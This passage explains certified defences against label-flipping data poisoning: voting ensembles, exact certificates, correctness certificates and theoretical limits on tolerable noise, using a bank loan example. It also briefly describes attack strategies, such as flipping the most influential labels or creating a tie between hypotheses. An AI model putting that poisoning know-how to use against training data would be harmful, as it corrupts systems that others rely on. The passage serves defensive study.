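If a tie would go to the runner-up, the lead has to be reduced by one before it is halved. Suppose the bank trains 101 classifiers, and 70 classify an applicant as a good risk and 31 as a bad one. The lead is 39, so the bank can certify the prediction against 19 flips. After 19 changed votes, "good" still wins by 51 to 50, and one more would reverse the result. To certify the prediction against 50 flips, all 101 classifiers would have to make the same prediction, although each was trained on only about ten of the bank's 1,000 applications.

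In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many flips each classifier can withstand, rather than assuming that one flip always changes a vote. If changing each of the bank's votes took at least three flips, changing 20 votes would take at least 60, so the prediction would be safe against 59.

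This calculation is simple for a strongly regularised SVM with two classes. Every training example has equal weight, so the prediction depends on the sum of the labels (+1 or −1), each multiplied by its example's similarity to the input. The most efficient attack flips the labels that contribute most to the current result, one at a time, until the sum changes sign. The number of flips is the exact minimum needed to change the prediction.

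On CIFAR-10, their certificates covered a median of 219 flips among correctly classified images with ten parts and 173 with 1,000 parts. A single classifier trained on all the data kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks and approximate for real ones. *Deep Partition Aggregation* had already certified at least half of all CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 flips, compared with 175 for randomised smoothing. Its results are not directly comparable with the figures above, because it used different classifiers and counted misclassified images too.

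These figures cover many of the attacks that are too small to see in the total, but they fall well short of the 1,500 flips in Dey and Islam's tests of FLIP. On the easier task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) obtained certificates for attacks on up to 3.5% of the training set, even if the attacker could change both images and labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends certificates against label flips to networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

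### Stable predictions can still be wrong

*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2025) distinguishes certificates that a prediction would not change if training data were corrupted from certificates that it is correct. A classifier that called every loan applicant a good risk, whatever its training data, would be immune to label flips but wrong about every bad risk. A correctness certificate assumes that the true rule is sufficiently simple and that the number of bad examples is within a set limit. The learner considers every sufficiently simple rule that disagrees with no more labels than that limit. Under these assumptions the true rule is one of them, so if they all make the same prediction, it is correct.

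In the earlier example of ten applicants, the one who spends 12% of his income on debt is wrongly labelled "bad". If at most one label is wrong and the true rule is a single cut-off, that cut-off must lie between 21% and 40%, because any other would disagree with more than one label. The applicant at 12% must therefore be a good risk. A new applicant at 30% gets no certificate, because the cut-off could fall on either side of him. If the true rule could switch between good and bad twice, it could count everyone below 13% as bad, and the applicant at 12% would get no certificate either.

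Blum and Saless consider an adversary who adds examples, but the same reasoning works for one who flips labels. In that case accidental errors also count towards the limit, because every wrong label contradicts the true rule, whatever its cause. If 5% of the labels in a file are accidental errors, they use up much of the limit before any attack.

There is also a limit to how much corruption any learner can withstand. Diochnos proves a version of a result by Kearns and Li for malicious noise, in which an adversary may replace randomly selected examples, including their inputs. A learner that must keep its error below ε for every possible distribution of inputs can't tolerate a noise rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more. The limit is about 9.1% for an error below 10%, and 0.99% for an error below 1%.

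The proof uses two possible truths that produce the same data. Suppose 90% of a bank's applicants are employees, all known to be good risks, and 10% are self-employed people who are either all good risks or all bad ones. To keep its error below 10%, the learner has to find out which. The adversary replaces each example, with probability η (the noise rate), with a self-employed applicant who has the wrong label. Self-employed applicants then appear with the right label with probability 0.1(1 − η) and with the wrong label with probability η. These are equal when η = 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. The data then have the same distribution whether self-employed applicants are good or bad risks, so no learner can be right in both cases.

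An adversary who can change only labels, but can choose which ones, needs even fewer changes. If he flips each self-employed applicant's label with probability one half, he changes 5% of the file on average and leaves the same tie. If he can flip only labels picked at random, he can't create a tie at any noise rate below one half, because the true label stays more common. More data of the same kind won't break a tie, but one self-employed applicant's repayment record from a trusted source would.
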